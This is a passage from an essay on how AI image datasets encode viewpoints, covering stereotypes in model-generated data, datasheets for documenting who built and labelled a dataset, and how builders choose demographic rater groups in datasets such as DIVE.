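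The method has an obvious weakness as a way of adding viewpoints, because two AI models supplied nearly all the content. Image generators often reproduce national stereotypes, and here another model's ratings determined which pictures counted as faithful. Three experts who checked a sample rated the cultural accuracy of the art and architecture pictures at 2.9 out of 5, compared with about 4 from Qwen. CLIP may have learned to recognise the red thread without learning how people who honour Yuelao depict him.

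### Stating the viewpoint openly

The easiest fix is to document who made the dataset and how. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018 that every dataset come with a datasheet, in which the builders record why they made the dataset, how they collected the data and who labelled it. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) describes a version that software can read, with a field for the labellers' demographics, and uses the DICES dataset as an example.

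Such records make some research possible. Andrews and colleagues, for example, needed to know who had made each judgement in order to shuffle their labellers. It is less clear that disclosure changes how people use a dataset. Schuhmann used the Simulacra ratings despite the builders' warning about who the raters were, and developers mostly kept using the old ImageNet after its builders had published their review.

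Neither case tests datasheets fairly, because a warning deep in a web page is easy to miss and developers often keep old data for comparison. A better test would be to have several teams build the same dataset, with half of them filling in a datasheet as they work, and then compare the datasets.

### Who chooses the groups

Builders who include more groups still have to choose which ones. DIVE's builders used two genders because they could not recruit enough people of other genders for every combination of age and ethnicity. Some of their pictures are about religion, with prompts such as "muslim drinking", but they did not balance the raters by religion. Adding one more trait with two values would have doubled the number of groups from 30 to 60. Aroyo and colleagues likewise admit that they kept their list short to make recruitment and analysis manageable.

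Publishing every individual answer partly answers this objection, because other researchers can regroup the labellers and check whether a different division matters more. They can also model each person separately, as Andrews and colleagues did, and look for clusters without naming any groups beforehand. But they can study only the people the builder recruited and the traits the builder recorded. For example, nobody can tell from DIVE's published categories whether Muslim raters saw those pictures differently.
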